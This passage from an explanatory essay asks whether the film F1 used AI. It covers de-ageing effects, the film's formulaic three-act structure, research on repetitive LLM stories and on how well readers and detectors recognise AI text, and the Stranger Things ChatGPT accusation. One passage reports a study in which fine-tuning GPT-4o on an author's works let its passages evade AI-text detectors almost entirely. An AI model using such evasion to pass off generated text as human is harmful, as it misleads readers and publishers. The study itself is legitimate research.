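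Tudhope is quoted on the rights to the footage but not on Pitt's consent. Pitt starred in the new film, however, and seems to have liked the result. Kosinski says in CinemaBlend's *There's A Backstory To Why Brad Pitt Has That Wild ‘80s Haircut* (2025) that the young Hayes has one of Pitt's own hairstyles from the period, "which Brad is very proud of".

No detailed account of Metaphysic's work on *F1* seems to exist, but the company has explained its process for *Here*, and Tudhope's short description fits that process. In befores & afters' *‘Here’* (2024), the Metaphysic supervisor Jo Plaete says it starts with films in which the actor is the right age. Software finds the actor's face in them and collects images of it in many expressions, positions and kinds of light. The artists then choose which images to train the model on.

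The model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. *Neural Performance Toolset* (Plaete, Olivieri-Dancey and colleagues, 2025) describes Metaphysic's networks as custom autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which builds an approximate copy of the picture from that list. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the copy with the original and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, until the copies are good.

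Face swapping usually involves training one encoder with two decoders. For de-ageing, one decoder would learn to rebuild the actor's present face and the other his younger face. Because both decoders rely on the same encoder, the numbers it produces come to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the shape of the mouth and the direction of the light. The operator then gives the encoder a new picture of the older actor and sends the resulting numbers to the decoder for the younger face, which produces a young face with the expression from the new picture. Metaphysic's customised networks may differ from this in their details.

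The company repeats this for every frame. Artists match the colour and sharpness of each new face to the shot and blend it into the original head. They also correct mistakes. On *Here*, the model sometimes treated an older actor's drooping eyelid as a squint, and it could produce a face that looked more like Hanks's brother or cousin than Hanks. The artists had controls to adjust an eyelid or the direction of a gaze. When an actor turned too far from the camera for the model to work, they attached the last good frame to a rough three-dimensional head and used that for the rest of the turn.

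Tudhope described the process more loosely, saying that the model compares its estimate of how Pitt should look with how he does look and "basically gives you the difference". This implies that Pitt performed on camera at his present age and that Metaphysic changed his face afterwards. The result counts as generative AI, but nobody generated the whole scene from a text description.

The speed impressed Tudhope, who said the filmmakers got a version "very quickly" and could start working with it in the edit. According to Plaete, the full-quality model used on *Here* took about a second to produce a frame, whereas conventional rendering could take 25 hours. At a second per frame, ten seconds of film would need about four minutes of computing, not counting the time spent gathering the pictures, training the model and correcting the results.

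*Here* contains 53 minutes of replaced faces when the times for its four main actors are added together. The published accounts give no comparable figure for *F1*, neither the number of shots nor their length. The Creative + Tech Orbit refers only to "a sequence".

### Whether the tape is part of the opening crash

ILM, rather than Metaphysic, made the crash in Hayes's opening dream in *F1*, which looks like a VHS recording. *Building Belief at 200mph* (Benning, 2026), an article on ILM's website, describes how the company made it.

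ILM combined the archive footage of Donnelly's accident with new shots from Brands Hatch. Its supervisor, Eric Leven, had digitised his family's old VHS tapes, and the artists copied glitches from them onto the new shots. They entirely replaced the car that stood in for Ayrton Senna's, because it had the wrong air scoop and tyres. For the moment when Hayes loses control, a camera car drove normally around a bend. The artists then replaced the background and about 90% of the car, made the wheels shake and animated the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

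Neither Benning nor ILM's own summary of the work mentions Metaphysic, machine learning or any change to Pitt's face. The Creative + Tech Orbit doesn't mention ILM's dream sequence when it discusses the tape. The dream and the tape could overlap, if the dream includes a shot of the young Hayes with a face supplied by Metaphysic, but they could equally be separate, since CinemaBlend refers to both "archive video and flashback sequences". Without a source that connects them, the AI work belongs only to the old videotape, and ILM's crash is an example of conventional effects.

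### Digital effects are not all AI

The effects teams report no AI in the great majority of the shots they describe, so the film's total of 2,500 effects shots doesn't prove Foster right. The Academy's visual effects branch was judging all the effects work when it nominated *F1*. Dawson, who launched the real car off the ramp, was one of the four nominees. befores & afters' *And the Oscar for Best Visual Effects goes to…* (2026) records that they lost to the team behind *Avatar: Fire and Ash*.

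It is also wrong to answer Foster by saying that *F1* used no AI, or that everything in it was real. Film marketing often encourages the second belief. Leven complained to Benning about a trend of marketing films as having few or no visual effects, and said he would like people to talk about the real filming and the effects together. Most of what we know about *F1* comes from interviews its makers gave while promoting it, when they had good reason to emphasize the real driving. They could also have used machine learning for a routine task, such as cutting a figure out of its background, without thinking it worth mentioning.

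In January 2026, the films competing for a visual effects nomination showed their work to Academy voters. *Takeaways From The 2026 Best Visual Effects Oscar Bake-Off* (Next Best Picture, 2026) reports that the *Frankenstein* team stressed that it had used no generative AI. The article mentions no such claim from the *F1* team, and such a claim would have been false.

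## How closely F1 follows the standard screenplay structure

Foster's first piece of evidence was that *F1* has "exactly the structure that you would learn in school". She was mostly right. The main events come in the order that screenwriting manuals recommend, and at least one turning point comes at almost the exact minute they recommend. But Hollywood had been using the same structure, and much of the same story, for decades before language models could write scripts.

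### What screenwriting students learn

The standard screenplay structure has three acts. The first introduces the hero and the problem, the second makes the problem worse, and the third resolves it. Syd Field popularised this structure in *Screenplay* (1979) by giving each act a page count. He assumed a 120-page script, with roughly 30 pages for the first act, 60 for the second and 30 for the third. A page takes about a minute on screen. A "plot point", an event that turns the story in a new direction, comes near the end of each of the first two acts. Field later added a midpoint, which splits the second act in half.

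Blake Snyder was more exact in *Save the Cat!* (2005), where he divided a 110-page script into 15 "beats" and said where each should fall. On page 12, an event that other teachers call the inciting event upsets the hero's ordinary life. The hero commits to a new situation on page 25. At the midpoint, on page 55, he seems to win or lose something important and the stakes rise. The low point comes on page 75. By page 85 he has found a way to fight back, which begins the third act and leads to the climax. Snyder also wanted the last image to be the opposite of the first, to show how much the hero had changed.

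### F1 in three acts

When the film opens, Hayes lives in a van and races for whoever will hire him. He has just helped win the 24-hour race at Daytona when Ruben, his former teammate, offers him a seat at APXGP. The team must win one of the season's nine remaining races, or its board can force a sale.

At Silverstone, Hayes and Pearce race each other instead of cooperating, and both crash out. In Hungary, Hayes causes collisions on purpose to make the officials slow the race, which lets Pearce finish tenth and score the team's first point of the season. At Monza, Hayes tells Pearce to wait for the straight before overtaking. Pearce attacks early, crashes and misses three races with burns. When he returns, in Belgium, he deliberately drives into Hayes. Kate McKenna, the technical director, makes the two men play poker together, and they start to get on.

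Then an anonymous accuser claims that Kate's improvements to the car are illegal, and the team has to remove them. Hayes crashes in Las Vegas. Ruben discovers how dangerous Hayes's old injuries are and fires him. Peter Banning, a board member who wants the team to fail, tries to buy Hayes off, but Hayes refuses and persuades Ruben to take him back for the last race.

The table scales the manuals' page numbers up to the film's 155 minutes.

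| Stage | Expected minute | Event in *F1* |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting event | 17 | Ruben offers Hayes a seat |
| End of act one | 35–39 | Hayes joins the team at Silverstone |
| Midpoint | 78 | Hayes's trick in Hungary works, or Pearce crashes at Monza |
| Low point | 106 | Hayes crashes in Las Vegas and Ruben fires him |
| Start of act three | 116–120 | The authorities clear Kate's car and Hayes returns |
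| Climax | Close to the end | Hayes wins in Abu Dhabi |

The start of act three fits the standard structure best. plot.fyi's *Plot Summary (F1)* puts the line in which the team learns that somebody forged the documents used against Kate at 1:56:28 in the subtitles. Three quarters of the 155-minute running time is 1:56:15, so the line comes 13 seconds late. The match is this close partly by luck, because the running time includes the end credits. According to plot.fyi's *The Monza Crash*, the replay that clears Hayes of blame for the accident includes the team's radio message telling Pearce to be patient, at 1:48:33. Hayes's recovery therefore begins soon after the point where Snyder would put the hero's worst moment. The site is anonymous and seems to be partly machine-written, and its timings are more reliable than its interpretations.

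The first act is shorter than the manuals recommend. Mirrione, the film's editor, told Boris FX that everything before Silverstone was a "prologue" and that "the actual movie" started with the cut to the circuit. He also said the audience has just spent ten minutes getting to know Hayes when the team meets him. Even if that was a loose estimate, Hayes enters his new world well before minute 35.

The midpoint is harder to identify. WBUR's *High-octane blockbuster 'F1' is a crowd-pleasing throwback* (2025) places an announcer's line comparing the race to the 1990s about halfway through the film. The line suggests that Hayes is doing well at that point, which Snyder's structure would allow. The anonymous plot.fyi analysis *two-paths-reasoning-f1* also puts the Hungarian race near the halfway mark, but it chooses a later scene as the midpoint, when Hayes grabs Pearce after the collision in Belgium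 and accuses him of sabotaging Ruben's team. It chooses this scene because Hayes is defending the team for the first time, not just himself.

An analyst who can choose from several candidates for each stage can make almost any film fit. Another page on plot.fyi divides *F1* into five acts and 40 beats. Somebody once broke down the screenwriter John August's script for *Big Fish* into five plot points, including a "first culmination". August agreed that the events happened on the pages listed, but he had never used that term and doubted that the exercise was much help. A close fit with a manual therefore doesn't prove that the writer, whether a person or an AI, was following one.

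Readers can test the structure more strictly using the script itself. SimplyScripts' *Roofman and Bugonia screenplays* (2025) links to a copy of the *F1* screenplay that Deadline, a trade news site, hosts during awards season. The copy is undated, so it shows where each event falls in the script but not when Kruger put it there.

### Where the film departs from the pattern

Snyder advises that the hero should end the story a different person, but it is debatable whether Hayes does. The National's *F1 The Movie review* (2025) says he "is not a changed man" at the end and has no great epiphany. He leaves the team and drives to Mexico for an off-road race. When a stranger warns him that the pay is poor, he replies that it isn't about the money, nearly the same answer he gives before he joins APXGP. The last image therefore nearly repeats the first, the reverse of what Snyder advises.

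The analyst at plot.fyi disagrees, pointing to the final race, where Hayes gives up his own chance of winning to hold off Lewis Hamilton and tells Pearce, "Go win it, kid." He has learned to race for a teammate. Then Hamilton and Pearce collide, and Hayes wins. Both readings are fair, since he races differently by the end but lives the same way. His accidental victory follows a common pattern in which a hero makes a sacrifice and is rewarded for it.

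The film also limits what its underdogs can achieve. Hayes never has a chance at the championship, as The National points out, and the team needs only one good race. The conflict comes mostly from inside the team, as Kosinski planned. Apart from being an insider, Banning is a conventional villain who uses forged papers and a bribe.

Mirrione described another small departure. He had expected to add shots of the crowd reacting, which he called "kind of a trope" of sports films, but he used the reactions of the main characters instead. He concluded that editors use crowd shots to hide missing material, and that he didn't need them because the real crowds were already visible behind the cars.

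Kruger considered a less familiar story before settling on the comeback plot. He told *The Hollywood Reporter*, in an interview quoted by plot.fyi, that Hayes was the team's manager in an early version and did not drive right away. The filmmakers put him back in the car because it was "the most cinematic version".

### Earlier films with the same story

*F1* closely resembles *Days of Thunder* (1990), which its producer, Jerry Bruckheimer, made with Don Simpson after *Top Gun* (1986), their film about competitive young fighter pilots. Final Draft's *Writer Ehren Kruger Helps F1* describes *Days of Thunder* as "Top Gun on a racetrack". Tom Cruise plays a talented, reckless newcomer to NASCAR, the American stock-car series, who fights with a rival, ends up in hospital after a crash, falls in love with his doctor and comes back to win the Daytona 500. *F1* also has a struggling team, a feud,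 a crash, a romance with a professional woman and a final win. The main difference is that the lead is the older man and the reckless newcomer is his teammate.

*Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) had already made that change. Cruise's pilot, now middle-aged, returns to train younger ones, including one who resents him. His superiors remove him from the job before the big mission, he proves he can do it, and they put him in charge of the attack. Hayes's sacking and return serve the same purpose at the same stage of *F1*. Kosinski directed both films, Bruckheimer produced both and Kruger worked on both scripts, which is enough to explain the resemblance. SlashFilm's *F1 Review* called the new film a perfect companion piece, and The National wrote that Kosinski had moved *Maverick*'s "winning formula from one cockpit to another".

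The baseball film *The Natural* (1984) may be an even closer match. Cinema Scholars' *F1: The Movie Review* summarised the plot of *F1* and asked whether anyone would be surprised if Hayes had scratched a lightning bolt on his car and named it Wonderboy, after the hero's bat in *The Natural*. Robert Redford plays that hero, an ageing player whose career stopped early because of a terrible injury. His story includes nearly every turn of the last third of *F1*. His team's co-owner needs the team to lose so that he can take over his partner's share, and tries to bribe the hero. The hero's old injury threatens to kill him, but he plays in the deciding game and wins it.

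Bruckheimer was open about the film's debt to older ones. "It's Rocky," he told Deadline, in a quotation reproduced on plot.fyi, adding that everyone wants second chances and redemption. Final Draft, which sells screenwriting software, traces some conventions of racing films to *The Speed Kings*, a nine-minute comedy from 1913. Its article also lists the stock elements of *Gran Turismo* (2023), a film about a video-game player who becomes a racing driver. These include a former driver, a business in financial trouble and a competitor nobody thinks should be there, all of which also appear in *F1*.

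### The dialogue

Foster also complained that the actors spoke their lines as a computer would have written them, each "exactly" right for its moment. When the film reached British streaming in December 2025, Top Gear's *10 of the most memorable quotes from F1 the Movie* (2025) made a similar point, collecting lines under the motto "Because subtext is overrated". In one, Ruben tells his colleagues that some people see Hayes as "a guy who lives in a van, a gambling junkie who missed his shot". In another, a commentator says of Pearce, "This is not where you want to be, in last place."

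Several lines come in matched pairs. When Hayes complains that Pearce is cocky and arrogant and has a lot to learn, Ruben answers that Hayes was cocky and arrogant and had a lot to learn. An engineer reports that two cars are still in the race, and Pearce replies, "Then we've got a team." Kate asks the two drivers how old they were when their fathers died, and both answer 13. Top Gear's writer noted that nobody mentions the coincidence again.

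These lines support Foster's description because each has one clear purpose, such as giving a character's history or stating the theme, and leaves little for the audience to work out.

The filmmakers had practical reasons for being so direct. Many viewers knew nothing about Formula One, and Mirrione wanted even a pit stop lasting under three seconds to make sense to them. He also described a dispute over an exchange in which a waitress asks Hayes what it's about, if not the money. Some colleagues wanted to cut it, and the filmmakers held test screenings without it. After watching that version, they restored the obvious line because two later scenes depend on it and because they thought it important "to just say it out loud".

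The filmmakers were sometimes more restrained. Mirrione tried bringing in the music when Ruben tells Hayes he could be the best in the world for a day, but felt this gave away Hayes's decision. He delayed it until the waitress's question so that viewers could answer it themselves.

### What critics said about the writing

Reviews in June 2025 were good overall, and Rotten Tomatoes counted 82% of 368 reviews as positive. But few critics praised the writing, and some who enjoyed the film were scathing about the script. Pajiba's reviewer called the film "exhilarating" and the script "terrible". CinemaBlend's *F1 Review* praised the races but described the sports-film clichés as overwhelming, under a line telling readers they had seen this movie a hundred times. Euronews (2025) called Kruger the weak link and his screenplay formulaic. ScreenAnarchy's *F1: THE MOVIE Review* (2025) called the screenplay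 "schematic" and "underdeveloped", with "often banal dialogue" that the cast delivered believably. Matt Oakes (2025), in *F1’s Big-Screen Thrills Slicked by a Boneheaded Script*, called the film "a largely cliché-ridden sports drama".

The film's defenders mostly agreed that its story was familiar but denied that this mattered. The National's critic, who gave the film four stars out of five, compared the story to the chassis of a racing car, which always looks roughly the same, and said that the engine is what counts. Time's reviewer found the film "so vital, and so fun", partly because the actors did their own driving. Others thought the spectacle could not make up for the writing. TheWrap's *‘F1 The Movie’ Review* called the film superficial and self-important, and BFI's *F1 the Movie* used the phrase "minimal storytelling" in its headline.

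In March 2026, three months before Foster's comments, Manav Musunuru, a student critic at *The Brown Daily Herald*, made the same point about structure without mentioning AI. He wrote that the "classic three-act structure" made the plot "overly neat, predictable and thoroughly unstimulating".

Movies We Texted About's *‘F1: The Movie’ Review* came closer to Foster's suggestion of a computer at work, though it compared the film to the product of statistics, not generative AI. To the reviewer, the film seemed to follow the same "numerical algorithm" as in *Moneyball*, another Pitt film, in which a statistician picks baseball players by calculation. The review said the story combined clichés from other blockbusters "to get the best possible outcome in a test screening". Test audiences did lead to changes in *F1*'s opening.

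## Whether a formulaic story is evidence of AI writing

A formulaic script is only very weak evidence that a language model wrote it. Models do tend towards familiar plots, as Foster's remark implies, but so do the people who write blockbusters.

### Why language models repeat themselves

A language model writes by prediction, so it is more likely to produce events that would fit many stories. In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave the beginning of this story to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark.

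The researchers then measured this kind of repetition in 100 stories. Half came from a Reddit forum where amateurs write to a prompt, and half were Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 wrote their own versions from the same prompts or opening sentences. The researchers cut every story into segments of 30 or 50 words and had the model write 20 alternative continuations at each break. GPT-4 then checked how many of these contained the same event as a later segment of the story. A segment's score is the negative logarithm of that share, averaged so that events the model could guess from early in the story count most. An event that always appeared in half of the continuations would score about 0.7, one that always appeared in a single continuation out of 20 would score 3, and one that never appeared would score almost 14.

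Human stories scored more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores hardly changed, so the two models were repeating each other's ideas as well as their own. The score also agreed moderately well with how surprising four human readers found each segment.

Some prompts led both people and GPT-4 to write predictable stories, with a correlation of 0.48 between the scores of human and GPT-4 stories written to the same prompt. *F1* began with a premise that earlier films had used, so its story was likely to be predictable whether a person or an AI wrote it.

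Models repeat themselves more than prediction alone can explain. After the initial training, developers post-train a model by showing it good answers and rewarding the kinds people prefer. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four recent models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. More than half had a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name that appeared 900 times as often as in a sample of contemporary novels.

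One of the four models, OLMo, has public training data, so the researchers could look for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words, but the share rose from 3% in the first stage of post-training to 11% in the last. They suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving a small stock of harmless stories. The stories a model writes most often are therefore not necessarily the ones Hollywood tells most often. When not given a subject, these models wrote about lighthouse keepers and clockmakers, who have little in common with Sonny Hayes.

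Newer and larger models are still repetitive. Thennal D K and Hatzel found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) that stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more alike than stories people wrote from the same 44 prompts. Human judges read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story came from a model, they chose a different model's story over a person's 91% of the time. Even when the first story was by a person, they chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 comparisons. The researchers concluded that the best models write something close to an average of human stories. Telling a model what to avoid, or increasing the randomness of its choices, did little to make the stories more varied.

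All three studies compare large numbers of stories, but Foster was judging one film. Xu and colleagues point out that a single AI story can seem quite original to a reader who hasn't seen the model's other attempts. *F1* looked familiar because it resembled *Days of Thunder* and *Top Gun: Maverick*, both written by people.

### What AI plots look like

Individual stories contain some clues to whether AI wrote them. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies, worked out a prompt for each, and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write their own versions. The resulting 61,608 stories averaged about 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the plot jumps in time. Using only the answers about narrative, not style, a classifier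 separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2% on a measure that combines both kinds of error.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choices decide the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Dialogue used for philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

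*F1* would get a mixed result. Its characters state the theme aloud, and the plot mostly moves forward through one racing season, both more typical of the models. But the film also has a romance and a boardroom plot, and it opens with a dream of an old crash. Hayes cheats in Hungary, then wins the last race because two other drivers collide. The film is also full of real teams, drivers and sponsors, whereas the models usually avoided naming real brands and places.

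These comparisons are rough because the human stories came from anthologies of short fiction, whose writers have more freedom to be obscure than the writers of an expensive film for a worldwide audience. A classifier whose examples of human writing all came from anthologies might well mistake an ordinary blockbuster script for AI writing.

The signs of AI writing also change from one generation of models to the next. Xu and colleagues observed that GPT-4's stories often rushed to an abrupt ending and left the suspense unresolved. The 2026 models in *StoryScope*, however, left fewer loose ends than the human writers did. GPT-4 was the best-known model during the months in 2023 and 2024 when the makers of *F1* had time to rework the script. Compared with GPT-4's stories, the film's neatly resolved plot looks more like human work.

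A Chinese study, *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), describes a plot closer to that of *F1*. Popular Chinese AI models, given the openings of novels to continue, repeatedly wrote the same three-part story, in which a hero sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs. That plot fits *F1*, but it also fits *Rocky* and a large share of all adventure stories.

Research on screenplays has mostly measured quality. In *CML-Bench* (2025), seven models wrote film scripts from summaries of existing ones and scored below the human versions, especially on coherent dialogue, consistent characters and plausible plots. Foster described a different fault in *F1*, that every line was exactly right for its moment. In *Beyond Direct Generation*, Lei, Zong and colleagues (2025) did better with a system that writes the story as prose before converting it into a script. In blind ratings by professional screenwriters,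 its screenplays reached 82.7% of the human level.

### How well people and software recognise AI writing

Most people can't reliably tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments. In six of them, with 4,600 participants in total, people judging short self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

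People who often write with language models are much better at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by a model given the same headlines. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of GPT-4o's articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. The five frequent users identified 93% and mislabeled about 4%.

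Those five then read articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, along with two sets that the researchers had disguised, one by paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles and the other by instructing o1-Pro to avoid typical signs of AI. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. Individually, they were less reliable. One took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and so caught only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. Another, in the round with Claude, mistook 30% of the journalists' articles for AI writing.

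The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.4. They took any neutral tone or fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overuse. Foster's certainty, even if she was entirely serious, is therefore weak evidence that she was right. Her half-century of reading scripts should make her a very good judge of whether one is conventional, but the readers who did well in this experiment had long experience of AI writing, and her published comments don't show that she has.

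An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The best one on the same 300 articles was Pangram, a commercial product. It matched the experts' vote by catching 99.3% of the AI articles, but it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the journalists' articles. Binoculars, a free detector, caught 60% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles at its more sensitive setting, but only 7% of the disguised o1-Pro articles. Binoculars also did poorly on the long stories in *StoryScope*, where detectors trained on similar stories were almost perfect.

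In fiction, a determined user can defeat even the best detectors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words, written in the style of award-winning authors by graduates of leading American writing programmes and by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The detector Pangram caught 97% of the passages that the models wrote from instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. Pangram caught only 3% of the resulting passages, and another detector, GPTZero, caught none. Neither detector misidentified a human-written passage as AI. The median cost was $81 per author.

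The readers in this experiment chose the passage they thought was better, without knowing who had written it. When the AI passages were the models' first attempts, the 28 readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human ones. Their odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. The 516 general readers leaned toward the AI passages, and the corresponding figure was 1.82. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages, with estimated probabilities of 58% for the trained readers and 70% for the others. So the quality of a piece of writing isn't a dependable sign of whether AI wrote it.

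### Why a finished film is harder to judge

All these readers and detectors worked from written text, whereas Foster heard actors speak the lines. The experts cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, and both are harder to examine while watching a film. Much of the evidence in prose fiction is also in the narration. In *StoryScope*, for example, 81% of AI stories mostly conveyed emotion through physical sensations, such as a tightening chest, compared with 38% of human ones. In a film, actors convey those sensations through their performances.

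Several people may change a line before the audience hears it. Actors can rephrase it on set, and an editor can cut the half that sounded artificial or the reply that made it sound natural. If a model had written the first version of a scene in *F1*, the rewrites, Hamilton's corrections and the test screenings could have removed most signs of AI writing. The same process could also make human dialogue sound mechanical, because the filmmakers restored an obvious line when viewers needed it.

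Light editing changes a story's wording more than its plot. *StoryScope* reports that when Gemini removed clichés and other typical faults from 278 of its own stories, the paper's classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But the makers of *F1* changed the structure as well as the wording.

Somebody could run a detector on the published screenplay, which at least provides exact words. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a screenplay is mostly short speeches and brief descriptions in a strict format, and several people worked on this one. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer make no claims even about scientific papers or social media posts, which are continuous prose.

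A novel is easier to test for AI writing than a film is, because readers have the whole text in nearly the form the writer left it. According to *StoryScope*, the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after it was assessed as about 78% AI-generated. It was the first commercially published novel to lose its publisher over such an allegation.

### A worked example

If AI scripts are rare, a formulaic script is weak evidence of AI writing, even if AI scripts are formulaic more often than human ones. Suppose that a language model wrote 1% of the scripts for films like *F1*, and that 90% of those scripts and 60% of the human ones seem formulaic. All three figures are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

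Out of 10,000 scripts, AI would have written 100, and 90 of those would seem formulaic. People would have written the other 9,900, and 5,940 of those would seem formulaic. AI would therefore have written 90 of the 6,030 formulaic scripts, or about 1.5%. Noticing that a script is formulaic raises the chance that AI wrote it from 1% to about 1.5%.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's frequency among AI scripts to its frequency among human ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so the odds become 1 to 66. The table changes one assumption at a time, and its figures are also hypothetical.

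| Assumption | Scripts by AI | AI scripts that seem formulaic | Human scripts that seem formulaic | Chance that a formulaic script is by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1% | 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| AI scripts are very rare | 0.1% | 90% | 60% | 0.15% |
| AI scripts are fairly common | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Half of all scripts are by AI | 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Every AI script is formulaic | 1% | 100% | 60% | 1.7% |
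| Human scripts are just as formulaic | 1% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Human scripts are rarely formulaic | 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |

The chance that a formulaic script was written by AI depends far more on what share of scripts AI writes and how often people write formulaic ones than on how often AI does. Even if every AI script were formulaic, that chance would hardly change, so better proof that models write clichés wouldn't help Foster's case much. If AI writes 1% of scripts, formulaic stories would have to be 99 times as common in AI scripts as in human ones for a formulaic script to be equally likely to come from either.

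The published error rates can replace two of the invented figures, though they come from other kinds of writing. A lack of subplots, found in 79% of AI stories and 57% of human ones, would raise the chance of AI writing from 1% to 1.4%. An accusation from one of the inexperienced readers of articles would raise it to 1.1%. An accusation from one of the frequent users, who caught 93% of AI articles and wrongly accused 4% of human ones, would raise it to about 19%, so about four out of five such accusations would still be wrong.

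"Written by AI" is also a narrow claim. Many more writers may have asked a language model for help with a scene than have let one write a whole script. Suppose 30% of scripts involved some such help. Because people still wrote most of the words, these scripts would be only slightly more likely to be formulaic, perhaps 65% of them compared with 60% of the rest. A formulaic script would then have a 32% chance of involving AI, compared with 30% for any script. It is therefore more plausible that *F1*'s writers had some help from AI than that AI wrote the whole script, but the film's familiar plot is only weak evidence of such help.

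### The accusation against Stranger Things

Six months before Foster's remark, viewers accused the makers of the Netflix series *Stranger Things* of using ChatGPT. The series had ended on New Year's Eve 2025 with a two-hour finale that divided its audience. On 2 January, as Looper recounts in *The Stranger Things Documentary Only Made The Finale Controversy Worse*, a viewer on X joked that the makers seemed to have "asked ChatGPT to write a show perfectly calculated to annoy an editor". Others made similar remarks. At that point, the viewers' only basis for these remarks was their opinion of the episode.

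In mid-January, Netflix released *One Last Adventure*, a documentary about the making of the final season of *Stranger Things*. It showed the writers, led by brothers Matt and Ross Duffer, hurrying to finish the last episode under pressure from Netflix and the production team. In it, as Netflix Tudum's *Stranger Things 5 Documentary* confirms, Matt Duffer explains that filming began before they had a finished script for the finale. Gizmodo reported that viewers had spotted what looked like ChatGPT tabs on a computer one of the brothers was using.

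Some viewers doubted that the tab was ChatGPT, according to The Express Tribune's *‘Stranger Things’ creators accused of using ChatGPT to write script*. The documentary's director, Martina Radwan, raised the same doubt in a 13 January interview with *The Hollywood Reporter*, quoted by Elite Daily: "I mean, are we even sure they had ChatGPT open?" She then suggested that everybody has it open "to just do quick research", and said she couldn't understand how anyone could use it to write a story with 19 characters.

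Her answer settled very little. In The A.V. Club's *Stranger Things doc director offers bizarre non-defense of alleged ChatGPT use*, she says she did not see anyone use ChatGPT in the writers' room. Her testimony is useful because she was there, but a film-maker isn't present for every hour of the writing. In her remark about research, she also concedes that the tab could have been ChatGPT. The Duffers had not commented when Elite Daily published its story, and they don't appear to have answered the accusation since.

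The accusation therefore remains unproven. The evidence for it was better than Foster's evidence about *F1*, because a picture of a ChatGPT tab in a writers' room would show that a writer had the tool available while working on the script. It wouldn't show what the writer typed, or whether any of the reply was used in the finished show. Some fans also concluded, with just as little proof, that the brothers were taking ideas from other fans, because the same laptop had Reddit open.

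### What would be better evidence

Looper's writer thought it odd that the Duffers were writing the finale in Google Docs and not in Final Draft, the usual software for screenplays. But the choice is useful here because Google Docs can keep a dated history of changes. If that history showed a scene growing over several days, with false starts and corrections, it would suggest that a person typed it. A scene that appeared all at once would raise questions, although the writer might have pasted it from another document.

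The best evidence about *F1* would be similar:

- **Dated drafts.** A draft from before ChatGPT's release that already contained the main turning points would almost rule out AI as the source of the structure. Later drafts would show when each line of dialogue first appeared, and which writer delivered it.
- **Records from a language model.** A writer's saved conversations could show both the request and the reply. Anyone could then compare the reply with the finished scene.
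- **Contracts and written permissions.** These could show whether Apple let a writer use AI, though not whether the writer then did.
- **Disclosures.** A specific public statement, like Rebecca Zlotowski's about the images in *A Private Life*, would settle what it covered. A general promise that people made the film would be too vague to help.
- **Testimony.** A statement from Kruger or the other writers would count for more under oath, or if the drafts supported it.

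## How background actors are copied and paid

Foster was right that studios replicate background actors, or extras, the performers without lines who fill out a scene. Filmmakers were doing this long before generative AI. She proposed that a studio using an actor 20 times should pay him 20 times, which goes well beyond what American extras have won. Under their union's contract, an extra who appears 20 times in one crowd normally earns a single day's pay. But if a studio puts a digital copy of the extra into another film, it has to pay again.

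### Four ways to make a crowd

One long-established method is tiling. The crew films a group of extras in one block of seats, moves them to the next block and films them again from the same camera position, perhaps after they swap hats and coats. Artists then join the takes side by side, so 100 people filmed in ten positions look like 1,000. The pieces line up only if the camera stays still or repeats its movement exactly.

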